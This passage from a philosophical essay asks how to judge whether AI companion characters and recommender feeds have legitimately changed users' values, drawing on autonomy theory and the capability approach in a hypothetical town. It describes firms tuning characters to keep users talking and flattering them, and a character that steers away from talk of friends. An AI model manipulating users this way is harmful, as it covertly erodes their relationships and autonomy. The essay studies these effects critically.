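The effects on X were small or limited to particular issues, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party loyalty or in hostility between the parties. The effects were also on opinions rather than values. On this evidence, feeds can move some attitudes a little within weeks. It would take a much longer study to show whether small shifts add up to a change in values or cancel out. A chat character that talks to one person every evening may also work quite differently from a feed.

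### Signs that approval was produced

A curator can get approval by serving people well, by changing what they approve of, or by telling them what they like to hear. To find out which happened, an assessor should start with the company's records. These would show which signals the company trained on, how heavily it weighted them, and whether it released versions that its own testers had doubts about. OpenAI published an account of this kind only after the update had gone wrong, so the assessor may need a legal right to see the records.

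She can then check whether users give lower ratings to answers that are clearly bad. In the town, she might show people a conversation in which a character encourages a man to skip his brother's funeral because he would rather stay in and chat. If regular users rate this as highly as decent advice, their ratings are weak evidence of whether advice is good. The test also gives her a rough estimate of how often people would approve of a bad change, the hardest figure to get when weighing approval as evidence.

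To tell whether the service has improved or people have become easier to please, she could try the old and new versions of a product on people who have used neither. If the product had simply improved, these newcomers should also prefer the new version. Policy B would do no better than A with newcomers whose tastes it hadn't yet moved, so its whole gain of 12.5 points must come from moving people's tastes. The test can undervalue anything that takes time to appreciate, since newcomers might not enjoy the jazz either. It shows that tastes moved, but not whether they moved for the better.

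The assessor should also contact people months later and outside the product, including those who have stopped using it, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice. She could ask them both questions from the TikTok experiment: how much they would need to be paid to give up their own character, and whether they would pay for everyone's to disappear. A large gap between the answers suggests that people are staying because they fear being left out.

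Finally, she can tell people how the company tuned the product and ask again whether they approve. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on open argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. On the account they follow, people who were rationally persuaded understand why they changed their minds and can endorse the result, while people who were manipulated feel "played". They add that the line between the two may not be sharp, for instance when someone presents true facts selectively.

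Suppose the firm did tune its characters to keep users talking, and the researcher tells the 340 approving switchers about it. If 140 withdraw their approval, that approval had depended on not knowing about the tuning. She should tell a random half first, in case some people would have changed their answer just because they were asked twice. The 200 who still approve are harder to interpret. They may have thought about it and decided the companionship was worth having despite the tuning. But in the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the bias did not undo its effect on their attitudes, so the firm's tuning may have produced some of the remaining approval too.

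## Examining how the new values were acquired

The researcher could find out how the 200 who still approve came to hold their new values, instead of asking them again what they think of those values. People already do this with individuals. If a man spends a year with a sect and then signs his house over to it, his family will want to know what happened there, however calmly he explains his decision.

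Philosophers who hold a historical account of autonomy, or self-government, think a value is a person's own only if she acquired it in the right way. An assessor might be able to apply this test without relying on anyone's approval of the values or first deciding which values are better.

### Frankfurt's view that origins don't matter

The main rival to historical accounts comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from higher-order desires about other desires, such as wanting to be free of the craving. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) summarises his account, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it, wants it to lead her to act, and has no still higher-order aversion to wanting this. By this test, a smoker's craving is his own if he is at peace with it but not if he hates it.

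Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's claim that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, how he came to have it is irrelevant to his moral responsibility. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't require people to trace the origins of all their values, which nobody can do. It would be odd if a father had to investigate his childhood before he could call his love for his son his own.

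But Ines passes Frankfurt's test too easily. She wants to spend her evenings with her character, is glad that she wants to, and has no deeper reservations. That would be true whether she had found good company or the firm had worn down her interest in her friends. If the firm had changed only her first-order desires, she would still wish she wanted to go out more, and the test would reveal the conflict. Changing her higher-order desires as well removes the conflict, so a thorough change does better on the test than a partial one. Hyun (1999) makes the same objection in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, arguing that appealing to higher-order desires can't guarantee that a choice is autonomous, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too.

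### Two philosophers with the same values

In Alfred Mele's best-known example, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth cares more about other things until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Their desires no longer distinguish them, but most people feel that Ann's devotion to her work is her own and Beth's is not. Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that only their histories can explain the difference.

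Weimer describes two replies. The first accepts that Beth's values are as much her own as Ann's, which appears to be Frankfurt's position. The second holds that implanted values must leave some detectable defect, such as an inability to question them. But the brainwashers could leave Beth's ability to reflect intact and make the new values so central that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom thinks of judging them. That would be hard to detect, because most people treat their deepest values in much the same way.

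On Mele's account, which Weimer sets out, a value can be inauthentic if a person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values, and if, as a result, she cannot in practice get rid of it.

A good origin doesn't guarantee that a desire stays autonomous, either. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later decides to stop and finds that she can't. Her desire for heroin is no longer autonomous, even though she developed it autonomously.

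These examples support the idea that history matters, but they differ greatly from the town's case. In the cases Mele now prefers, manipulators give an exceptionally kind person the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent. The townspeople chose to talk to the characters, and their values changed over ten years. A test for them has to specify which ordinary influences are acceptable.

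### Christman's conditions

John Christman has made the most sustained attempt to do this. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she was attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. factors that inhibit self-reflection did not cause this lack of resistance, or would not have caused it;
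3. the self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later extended the model from desires to values and character traits, so we can apply it to Ines. If she noticed in year 3 that she was turning down invitations and didn't mind, she meets the first condition. If she never noticed, the question is whether she would have minded. The second condition excludes influences such as hypnosis, and might also exclude a character that changed the subject whenever she mentioned her friends. She would fail the third condition if she told herself that her friends had stopped calling when she knew she had stopped answering.

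In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman replaced these conditions with five others, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes in full. They concern a person's basic organising values and commitments. She is autonomous relative to one of them if:

1. she is competent to form effective intentions to act on it;
2. she has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
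3. she were to reflect on it critically, at length and in a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of how it arose, and
4. she would not then be alienated from it, which means feeling and judging that it can't be part of an acceptable story of her life;
5. nothing distorts this imagined reflection.

The third and fourth conditions belong together. Ines does not have to reflect on her history, as long as she would not be alienated from her new values if she did. Christman says alienation involves "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it", so mild regret is not enough.

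The 140 people who withdrew their approval when they learned about the tuning might well fail this test, if on further thought they wanted to lose the preference. The test can therefore identify people whose approval depended on not knowing about the tuning, but it is less clear what it can show about the other 200.

### Who reviews the history

Beth could read a full report on what the brainwashers did and be grateful to them, because they gave her a love of hard work, which she now thinks matters most in life. Weimer's objection to Christman's later theory is that a person's reaction to her history depends on her present mental structure, which is the same in both twins. If Ann wouldn't be alienated from her values, Beth presumably wouldn't be either.

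Quante presents a dilemma about the standard that the imagined reflection needs. If the standard comes from the person's own psyche, the influence may have shaped it. If it comes from general assumptions about what people need and want, the test is no longer about her in particular. Christman rejects outside standards for a similar reason in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), arguing that they separate autonomy from the decisions of real people and so no longer describe self-government.

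Beth might fail the fifth condition, because implanted values could count as something that distorts reflection. But then her own reaction to her history would no longer decide the matter, and an assessor would already have to know which origins are bad.

The 1991 version concerns resistance while a value is developing, when some of the old values are still in place. This seems safer, but it can miss a change that happens in small steps. Suppose Ines's rating of friendship fell by half a point a year, from 9 to 4. In year 0 she would have resisted a fall to 4. But each year she faced only the next half-point, and by then she already cared a little less than the year before, so she might never have resisted any single step. One could require her to consider the whole process at once, but the condition doesn't specify when. In year 0 she would judge by her old values, which could block the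 change, while in year 10 she would judge by her new ones.

Imagined reflection causes other problems. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes that irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have thought in a hypothetical situation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons* objects that someone who had never asked how she ought to live could count as fully autonomous because other people judged that she would have been content with the answer. This is an uncomfortable result for a theory meant to let people speak for themselves.

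Quante instead proposes that we stop looking for a complete list of conditions and presume that people are autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt, which we would then examine. This way, the researcher wouldn't have to prove that anyone's values are their own. A record showing that the firm rewarded its characters for keeping people at home would count as a reason for doubt, but the unfamiliarity of AI companionship would not. This seems the most workable use of the test, although it leaves open which reasons are good enough.

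### Hidden influence and the power to turn back

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, proposes one such reason. He argues that adaptive preferences, such as the fox's contempt for grapes he can't reach, undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference and she is necessarily unaware of that explanation. If Ines has never wondered why she prefers her character but could find out and still prefer it, the influence isn't covert. The fox, by contrast, could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

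Colburn distinguishes adaptation from character planning, in which people deliberately reshape what they want, as when a woman decides to learn to like early mornings. One of Colburn's notes complicates the distinction, because someone might openly decide to put herself in the hands of an expert in covert methods. A townsperson who asked for a character that would gradually make him less anxious about missing parties would be in that position. Colburn also leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough to make preferences independent.

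The autocomplete experiments are an awkward case for this criterion, because people's attitudes shifted even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. But most participants denied that the tool had changed their minds, and people can know that a tool is biased without knowing that it has changed what they think.

Ammann's criterion for legitimate value change puts more weight on what people can do about the influence. She asks how far they determined the process themselves, and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. For example, Daniel has an inkling that there is something worthwhile in jazz, so he keeps going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it.

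Her third case is closer to the town. Finley watches videos selected by a recommendation system and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. He had no prior inkling of this interest, and the company's commercial incentives shaped the selection more than any wish to broaden his tastes. He could have stopped more easily than Elsa, though such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

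She calls the proposal a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education. One drawback, which came up in her discussion with readers, is that the criterion will sometimes rule out improvements. For example, it would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, because nobody would have had a say in their own change.

### Nobody chooses a first culture

A girl in a fishing village learns to admire courage at sea from stories, praise and teasing, long before she can assess them. If values are her own only when she examined and accepted them as they formed, then hardly any of her values are. The same is true of the 300 townspeople who put friendship first throughout, and of the researcher. Christman starts his 1991 article from the point that no person is self-made, and he adds in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that some accounts of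 autonomy require more self-understanding than most people ever achieve. Because hardly any values pass this test, it can't distinguish the influence of AI curation from that of any other culture.

Nobody forms values free of outside influence, so the most promising way to assess how people acquired theirs is to ask how much criticism they heard and what other ways of living they saw. Most children grow up among people who disagree. A girl in a fishing town may have an aunt who left for the city and a teacher who thinks clever children shouldn't go into fishing. If every child in the town grew up talking to characters from one firm, all of which tended to make staying in seem attractive, fewer influences would counter that tendency.

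This also helps with children, who have no earlier values for an influence to override. The researcher can ask whether a girl who grew up with the characters is able to question her upbringing, even though the girl may never have had a love of human company to lose. Quante recommends using "alienation" for social conditions as well as individual feelings, so that it covers societies that make it hard for people to learn to evaluate themselves critically. A religious school that punishes its pupils' doubts does this kind of damage, while one that answers them does not, even if both teach the same creed.

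There may also be no manipulator, because a firm that just keeps its most popular characters can change its users without meaning to. Beth had brainwashers, but Mele's idea of bypassing doesn't depend on them. It depends on whether the influence went around her ability to assess her values, which an automated process could do too. The lack of a manipulator affects who is to blame more than whether the values are the users' own.

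There is usually no single event to inspect. If a feed selected 200 items a day for Ines, it would have made 730,000 selections in ten years, and perhaps none of them made a noticeable difference. Asking whether she consented to each would be hopeless. The assessor should examine the rule that chose them, since a slight tendency in the rule can matter more than any one item.

She can also ask whether she would keep a value after learning how she was influenced to hold it. Parents who taught their daughter to be honest can usually explain why, and she'll probably go on valuing honesty. If they taught her to think little of her own abilities so that she would stay at home and look after them, finding this out might change her mind. Robert Young proposed roughly this test in 1980. Christman objects that harsh enough conditioning could make someone identify with a desire even after she learns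 its source. She therefore learns much more from failing the test than from passing it.

### Autonomy as something other people help to provide

Relational accounts of autonomy include the people and institutions around a person, as well as what went on in her mind while her values formed. Baumann (2008) distinguishes two versions in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*. On causal accounts, relationships help a person develop and exercise autonomy. On constitutive accounts, her social position is part of what her autonomy consists in, so she may lack autonomy even if nothing is wrong with her thinking.

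On Marina Oshana's constitutive account, someone who has contentedly handed control of her life to another person isn't autonomous, however sincerely she approves of the arrangement. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), helped establish the wider relational approach. Stoljar discusses Joseph Raz's related view that autonomy requires adequate options, using the example of women who can become only nuns or wives.

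For Ines, this moves part of the inquiry from the past to the present. Suppose her friends have stopped inviting people round and the last choir has closed. On a constitutive account, she may now lack autonomy in how she spends her evenings, even if she came to prefer her character in an entirely reasonable way. The assessor can check this without knowing Ines's state of mind.

Christman resists constitutive accounts because he thinks they let outsiders overrule people's considered judgements about how to live. He also argues that some commitments are so central to who people are that it would be unrealistic to require the ability to give them up. A nun who could not imagine any other life may still be living her own. His objection is strongest against those who would deny the nun a voice, and weaker against a town that reopens the choir and leaves Ines free to ignore it.

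### Recommenders and the wish to want something else

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) is the most direct application of these ideas to AI curation. Brown argues that recommender systems affect people's authenticity through their self-understanding and through volitional alignment, the agreement Frankfurt describes between what people want and what they want to want.

Brown thinks current recommenders damage the first because they rely on behaviour, and a viewer may spend twelve seconds on a video only because his spouse is talking to him. Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set such limits and kept using them to the end. The experiment cut screen time by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people wish they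 wanted their phones less.

Comparing people's desires with the desires they would like to have does not help when people no longer wish to want something different. Suppose Ines spends three hours an evening with her character but would like to want only one. A company could help her cut down to one hour or make her comfortable with three. Either would bring her desires into line, so alignment alone gives no reason to prefer the first. Brown also cannot treat every new second-order desire (a desire about what to want) as a corruption, having accepted that people construct such desires throughout their lives, sometimes in response to a chance remark. Brown's proposal that recommenders ask users what they would like to see has the same weakness if the system has already changed what they would ask for.

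Explanations are somewhat more useful for self-understanding. In one of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and distances herself from her relatives. But the system may have shown her the posts because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. An explanation of why it chose them could prevent her mistake. A similar explanation could also help someone who comes to prefer AI characters because she wrongly believes she is the sort of person who can't make friends.

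But Ines may know that she values her character more than her friends, and why, and have no false belief for an explanation to correct. Brown does suggest that second-order desires should come from a vision of flourishing suited to the particular person. That might catch a system that changed all her desires together, but someone would have to judge what suits her without simply asking the new Ines. Brown's standard therefore works best against systems that leave people divided or mistaken about themselves.

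Giving users more control can also have a downside. Brown describes the journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things she hadn't asked for. If she had controlled her feeds completely, she might never have seen those recommendations. Some unchosen influences help people discover what they care about, so an assessor shouldn't count every unrequested recommendation against a company.

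### Questions for two switchers

Suppose the researcher turns all this into questions and puts them to Ines and to Martin, a retired bus driver who also switched. Both are among the 200 who still approve after hearing about the tuning.

| Question | Martin | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Did they seek the change, or notice it at the time? | He was curious, tried a character for a month and thought about whether he liked it | A character came with her phone contract, and she never noticed a change |
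| Did the influence leave their judgement intact? | His character talked about history and said goodnight when he did | Hers found a new topic whenever she mentioned going out |
| Could they turn back? | He stopped for a summer, then returned | She tried to cut down twice and gave up |
| Were criticism and other company within reach? | His daughter argued with him, and he still plays cards on Thursdays | Her friends had drifted away, and everyone she talked to had a character |
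| Do they still approve now that they know about the tuning? | Yes | Yes |

Only the last answer is the same for Ines and Martin, and it depends most on their present values. The other answers give a specific reason to doubt that Ines's preference is her own, and little reason to doubt that Martin's is. Unlike Beth, Ines could have thrown the phone away at any time. Her case lies somewhere between Finley's and Elsa's.

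The researcher shouldn't rely on Martin's and Ines's memories. Martin may remember his change as more of a thoughtful experiment than it was, and Ines may have forgotten weeks of hesitation. Old messages, dated usage records and the firm's design documents would be better evidence. Some of the answers will still require judgement. An assessor's own values may affect whether she sees a good conversation or a trick to stop the user from leaving.

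Even with good answers, the test doesn't show whether a new value is better or worse than the one it replaced. A bad origin makes a value suspect only because the person's endorsement is no longer good evidence for it. Elsa's cult had no right to make her love jazz, but jazz is still worth loving. Christman gives the example of someone who loves playing the piano but hates the methods of the teacher who taught him. Conversely, Martin may have freely and thoughtfully chosen a life that is worse for him.

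The older values also have a history. Some of the 700 who put friendship first in year 0 may have learned to do so from parents who shamed them for wanting to be alone. If the researcher questions only the switchers, she'll find fault only with the new values. If the old ranking had an equally poor origin, she can't decide which to prefer by comparing their origins. She could still conclude that the firm wronged Ines by steering her in a way she couldn't see or easily resist, and the town could forbid the practice without first settling whether Ines is better off.

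## Capabilities as a standard that does not depend on contentment

To decide whether Ines is better off, the researcher needs an account of what makes a life go well. Ines's satisfaction is an unreliable guide, because people who have very little are often satisfied with it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the capability approach largely in answer to this problem. Someone who uses it asks what people are really able to do and be, and does not treat their contentment as decisive.

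One of Sen's best-known examples comes from Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed health there in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, and Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Philosophers cite the figures Sen drew from the survey in the 1980s.

| How people described their own health | Widowers | Widows |
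|---|---|---|
| Ill or "indifferent" | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| "Indifferent" only | 45.6% | 0% |

Widows were among the poorest and worst-treated people in rural Bengal, so it would be surprising if they were that much healthier than widowers. Sen's explanation is that they had learned to expect so little that they didn't see their condition as poor. This is most plausible for "indifferent" health, which no doctor can test for, because whether a woman calls her health middling depends on what she thinks good health is like.

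The answers don't prove this explanation, because a widow who felt ill may have thought it improper to complain to an interviewer. Only a medical examination could show how ill she was. In later Indian surveys, people in Kerala, where lives are unusually long, report far more illness than people in Bihar or Uttar Pradesh. Keralans may expect better health, but they may also see doctors more often and so know more about their illnesses. Either way, an official who put clinics where people complained most would put many in the wrong places.

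Sen (1987) extends the point to politics in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, arguing that inequality within families can last because the women who lose by it come to see it as legitimate. If so, an absence of complaints is weak evidence that no one has grounds for complaint.

### Sour grapes and planned change

The social theorist Jon Elster made the fox and his grapes the standard example in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, explains that adaptation in Elster's sense happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster, like Colburn, distinguishes it from deliberate character planning. Suppose injuries end the careers of two violinists. One decides to learn to love teaching and works at it for a year. The other comes to believe that she has always found violins rather shrill,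 without realizing that her view has changed. They may end up equally content, but Elster would count only the teacher's contentment as autonomous.

Sour grapes are often detectable. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that people in Elster's examples disparage what they can't have instead of praising what they can. They often dislike it more than seems reasonable, and they quickly change their minds if it becomes available. This suggests a simple experiment. If the town reopened its choir and former singers who had called choirs tedious came back within a month, their distaste was probably sour grapes. If they stayed away, the researcher would learn less, because their tastes might have changed for good or they might be embarrassed about their voices.

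### Defining the problem by what it does to a life

Martha Nussbaum, the other main developer of the capability approach, relies on cases like Sen's. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, recounts Nussbaum's conversations with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The women had no electricity, teachers or bus service and didn't think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Nussbaum thinks justice requires more than asking whether such women are content. But she can't object to all adaptation, since she also thinks that a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird is better off for it. She says that telling these cases apart requires a theory of what people have a right to expect. Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum never spells out which preferences count as adaptive.

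The philosopher Serene Khader does spell it out. In the definition that Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if:

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
2. she formed it under conditions that were not conducive to her basic flourishing;
3. we do not think she would have formed it under conditions that were.

Khader's definition covers cases that Elster's account misses. A girl taught from birth that school is for boys never had a wish to attend that she could give up, so hers is not a case of sour grapes, but she may meet all three of Khader's conditions. Khader also worries that describing deprived people as lacking autonomy makes it easier to ignore what they say. She limits the definition to basic flourishing because cultures agree more about that than about the best kind of life.

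A widow who thinks she deserves less food than her brother-in-law probably meets this definition. Ines is harder to classify, because her life with the character may fall short of basic flourishing or may just be less good than another life would have been. The town was never poor, so a critic who says conditions there were bad would have to point to the firm's tuning or to how few of her friends still went out.

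It is also unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt, who analysed data on British people born in 1970 and found that, among sixteen-year-olds able to stay in full-time education, the choice to stay depended heavily on past deprivation. But David Clark found only limited support for the adaptation argument in research on poorer countries, and thought the evidence hard to interpret. Khader thinks adaptive preferences are real but warns that outsiders easily see them where there are none.

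### The case for adapted preferences

Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which people stop wanting what they are unlikely to get. This adaptation spares them disappointment and anxiety, and it can prompt them to think about what is worth wanting. Unlike the fox who calls the grapes sour, they don't have to believe anything false. A singer whose choir has closed can take up gardening without deciding that singing was a waste of time.

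Breakey also observes that people can't adapt to everything. Those who lose control over most of their lives tend to become helpless instead of content. He suggests that these limits may help to separate needs from mere wants. If so, the switchers' contentment would be some evidence that evenings with friends were only a want. But on Sen's account, the widows of Singur adapted to poor health, and good health is hardly a mere want, so people can apparently be content without something they need.

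Breakey reports that Bruckner defends an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. Bruckner admits that people can reflect and still endorse something irrational, so not just any reflection is enough, but requiring them to know everything relevant would be too much. On this view, the 340 may be like people who have grown to love a career they fell into. That is a good reason to let them continue, but it doesn't show whether another career would have suited them better.

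Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that whether a preference is adaptive makes no difference in itself to how much it should count. Nearly everyone's tastes are shaped partly by what was available. A woman who grew up beside a lake may love swimming, and nobody discounts her preference for that reason. When an adaptive preference does seem a poor guide, the reason is some other fault, such as a false belief or a threat, and preferences that aren't adaptive can have the same faults. If Dorsey is right, the researcher can stop asking whether Ines's preference is adaptive and look for those faults directly.

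The most serious challenge to the capabilities standard comes from disability. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. Others tend to discount disabled people's reports of their own wellbeing, as Reynolds observed, and some explain them away as adaptation to misfortune. Barnes replies that this begs the question by assuming that disability is a misfortune. Much of the hardship comes from inaccessible buildings, prejudiced employers and other people's pity, and outsiders who attribute it to the disability itself mistake difference for loss. Barnes can accept that deaf people miss out on some things, such as birdsong, since hearing people also miss out on things, including the life of a signing community.

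This is a reason not to dismiss the 340 as merely well adapted, but it doesn't show that they lost nothing. The widows also said they were well, yet their health was poor, which is bad for people on almost any view. To explain why the widows' contentment should worry us more than a deaf person's, we need an account of what people need, and the capability approach is an attempt to give one.

### Capabilities and functionings

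A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the standard example of fasting and starving. Both people go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. An assessor who recorded only functionings would miss the difference.

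A real opportunity takes more than permission or equipment. A bicycle gives a Dutch commuter many options because he can ride and the roads have cycle lanes, but it would give him very few in a desert. Capability theorists call these conditions conversion factors. They may be personal (being able to ride), social (neighbours who don't disapprove of women cycling) or environmental (the terrain and climate).

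People have countless capabilities, and some of them are worthless or worse. Ratti and Graves give the example of being able to become a hitman. Someone therefore has to say which ones matter. Sen has mostly left this to public discussion, while Nussbaum names ten central capabilities:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: including enough food and a place to live.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
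4. Senses, imagination and thought: using an educated mind, and enjoying and making works of one's own choice.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and forming attachments.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to live it.
7. Affiliation: living with other people, caring about them and having their respect.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
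9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, owning property and working on equal terms.

Nussbaum wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each of the ten capabilities. A person below the threshold in one has a claim to help, however well off she is in the other nine. Ratti and Graves point out that it isn't clear where the thresholds lie. In the town, someone would have to decide whether affiliation requires having five people to call on in a crisis, or two, or one.

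Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that her list of capabilities includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. Part of her answer to the charge of paternalism is that governments should secure each capability and let each person decide whether to use it. So Ines may spend every evening with her character, provided she has a real opportunity to do something else.

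### Declined or lost

Three of the ten bear most directly on the town. The researcher would need a separate measure for each.

| Capability | What she could measure | Someone who declines the opportunity | Someone who has lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical reason | Whether people can plan a different month of evenings and carry it out | Martin stopped for a summer and then returned | Ines tried twice to cut down and gave up |
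| Affiliation | Whether they can get three people to come to dinner within a fortnight | A woman with willing friends would rather stay in | A woman invites everyone she knows and nobody comes |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Whether they can write a letter of condolence without help | A man could write it but lets his character do it | A man can't get past the first line alone |

People's own estimates of what they can do may be unreliable, so the measures test it directly. Ines might say that she could see her friends whenever she liked, even though she hasn't tried for six years. The researcher could pay people to arrange the dinner, which would make lack of interest an unlikely reason for failing, and then find out what went wrong for those who failed.

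Suppose she does this with all 400 switchers, each of whom could have managed it easily in year 0.

| | Still good at keeping company | No longer good at it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has people who would come | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Has nobody who would come | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Only 160 of the 400 switchers have both the partners and the skill to go back, so only they are declining a real opportunity. The other 240 have lost it. Since 340 of the switchers approve of having switched, at least 180 of those who approve can no longer go back. They may not mind this loss, but the researcher would have missed it by asking only whether they approved.

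She should also test the 300 people who put friendship first in both years. Suppose 90 of them can't get anyone to come either. Their values haven't changed, so a survey of value change wouldn't show that they have lost something they still want.

Even the 160 may not be declining as freely as they seem. A capability theorist normally treats a decision not to use an opportunity as the person's own business. Robeyns warns in her LibreTexts chapter that this can be a mistake if the person's preferences are adaptive, and Burchardt's study suggests a way to check. The researcher could compare townspeople who have the same opportunities but whose characters the firm tuned differently. If 70 per cent of the heavily tuned stay in, compared with 30 per cent of the lightly tuned, the tuning probably accounts for much of the difference, as long as the groups were otherwise alike. She still couldn't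 tell which individuals would have gone out.

The results may also show gains in some capabilities and losses in others. Martin's character talks to him about history, and he might now follow arguments that he couldn't have followed ten years ago. That would be a gain in thought and imagination even if his neighbours had lost affiliation. Nussbaum doesn't let a gain in one capability make up for a loss in another below the threshold, and her list gives little guidance on how to weigh them above it.

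### Free to go out, with nobody to see

The 240 switchers who lost the opportunity lost no legal right. The hall is open, and nobody forbids them to hold a dinner. Like the last speakers of a language, they are free to take part but have hardly anyone to join them. Friendship depends on what other people want, so it can disappear through decisions that each person was entitled to make.

The capability approach protects Ines's freedom to stop accepting invitations, but when she does, her neighbour loses company. The town can't order her to be friends with anyone. It can make company easier to find by keeping the hall heated and paying a choir leader, and it could limit tuning that discourages people from going out. If that isn't enough, the town can use the approach to identify the neighbour's loss, but not to determine who has a duty to remedy it.

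Skills are easier to restore if someone notices their loss in time. People who haven't quarrelled with a friend for years may forget how to apologise, and may find ordinary conversation slow after talking to a character that is never bored. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites work by Ferdman that treats the loss of human capacities through deskilling as a structural threat to flourishing. The threat is greater for children, who may never acquire the skills. Nussbaum allows governments to require functionings of children, as compulsory schooling does, because children need them to have capabilities as adults. The town could therefore require children to spend time together without requiring anything of Ines.

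But people lose skills all the time, and often nobody is worse off. Few people can still harness a horse, but they can travel by car instead. A switcher might say that characters have replaced friends in the same way. This objection is hard to answer because Barnes's argument gives us reason not to define capabilities too narrowly. If affiliation meant chatting by voice, every deaf person who signs would count as lacking it, which is absurd. So the definition has to allow for other ways of achieving the same thing.

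A character may not provide the same thing. A person who signs still lives among people who need her and may be cross with her, whereas a character that is always available and never offended may give her company without asking anything of her. Nussbaum's affiliation includes showing concern for others as well as receiving it, so on that reading a character supplies at best part of it. A switcher could reply that people overrate being needed, particularly those who have never nursed a difficult relative, and the dinner test can't settle this disagreement.

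### Plenty instead of deprivation

Sen's widows and the women in Andhra Pradesh had few options, and they lowered their wishes to match. In the town, the characters gave people a new option and at first took nothing away. Someone who gains a new option may lose interest in an old one without needing to disparage it, unlike the fox who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them.

Voluntary choices can still lead to deprivation. Suppose the town's choir had 40 singers in year 0 and needs at least 20 to perform. Fifteen leave because they prefer their characters. The choir now has 25 singers and sounds thin, so six more leave, and the remaining 19 have to give it up. The first 15 chose to stop when they could have continued, whereas the last 19 would have carried on. The six are somewhere in between, since they left a choir that was already worse than the one they had joined. If the researcher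 finds all 40 content in year 10, she might reasonably suspect sour grapes among the last 19, but not among the first 15.

An assessor therefore needs to know whether people stopped wanting company before or after it became hard to find. If she looks only at year 10, she sees people content with few options and may conclude that they adapted to deprivation, while if she looks only at year 2, she sees people with more options than ever and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

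Recent writing on AI and flourishing focuses on the early stage, when the new wants appear. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan argues that when AI systems can do much of the valuable cognitive work, satisfying people's preferences may not improve their wellbeing, because a system can become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Ruan instead measures value by how much something contributes to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it.

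The claim is sound if it means that satisfying an induced want isn't *enough* for flourishing, but not if it means that induced wants never contribute to it. Policy B raised average satisfaction by giving half a service's users a new taste. Under Ruan's standard, that gain would not count until someone had shown that those users could do more as a result. Learning to follow jazz might qualify, but losing interest in anything longer than a minute would not. Ruan accepts that assessors have to choose the baseline, dimensions and thresholds openly before they measure anything.

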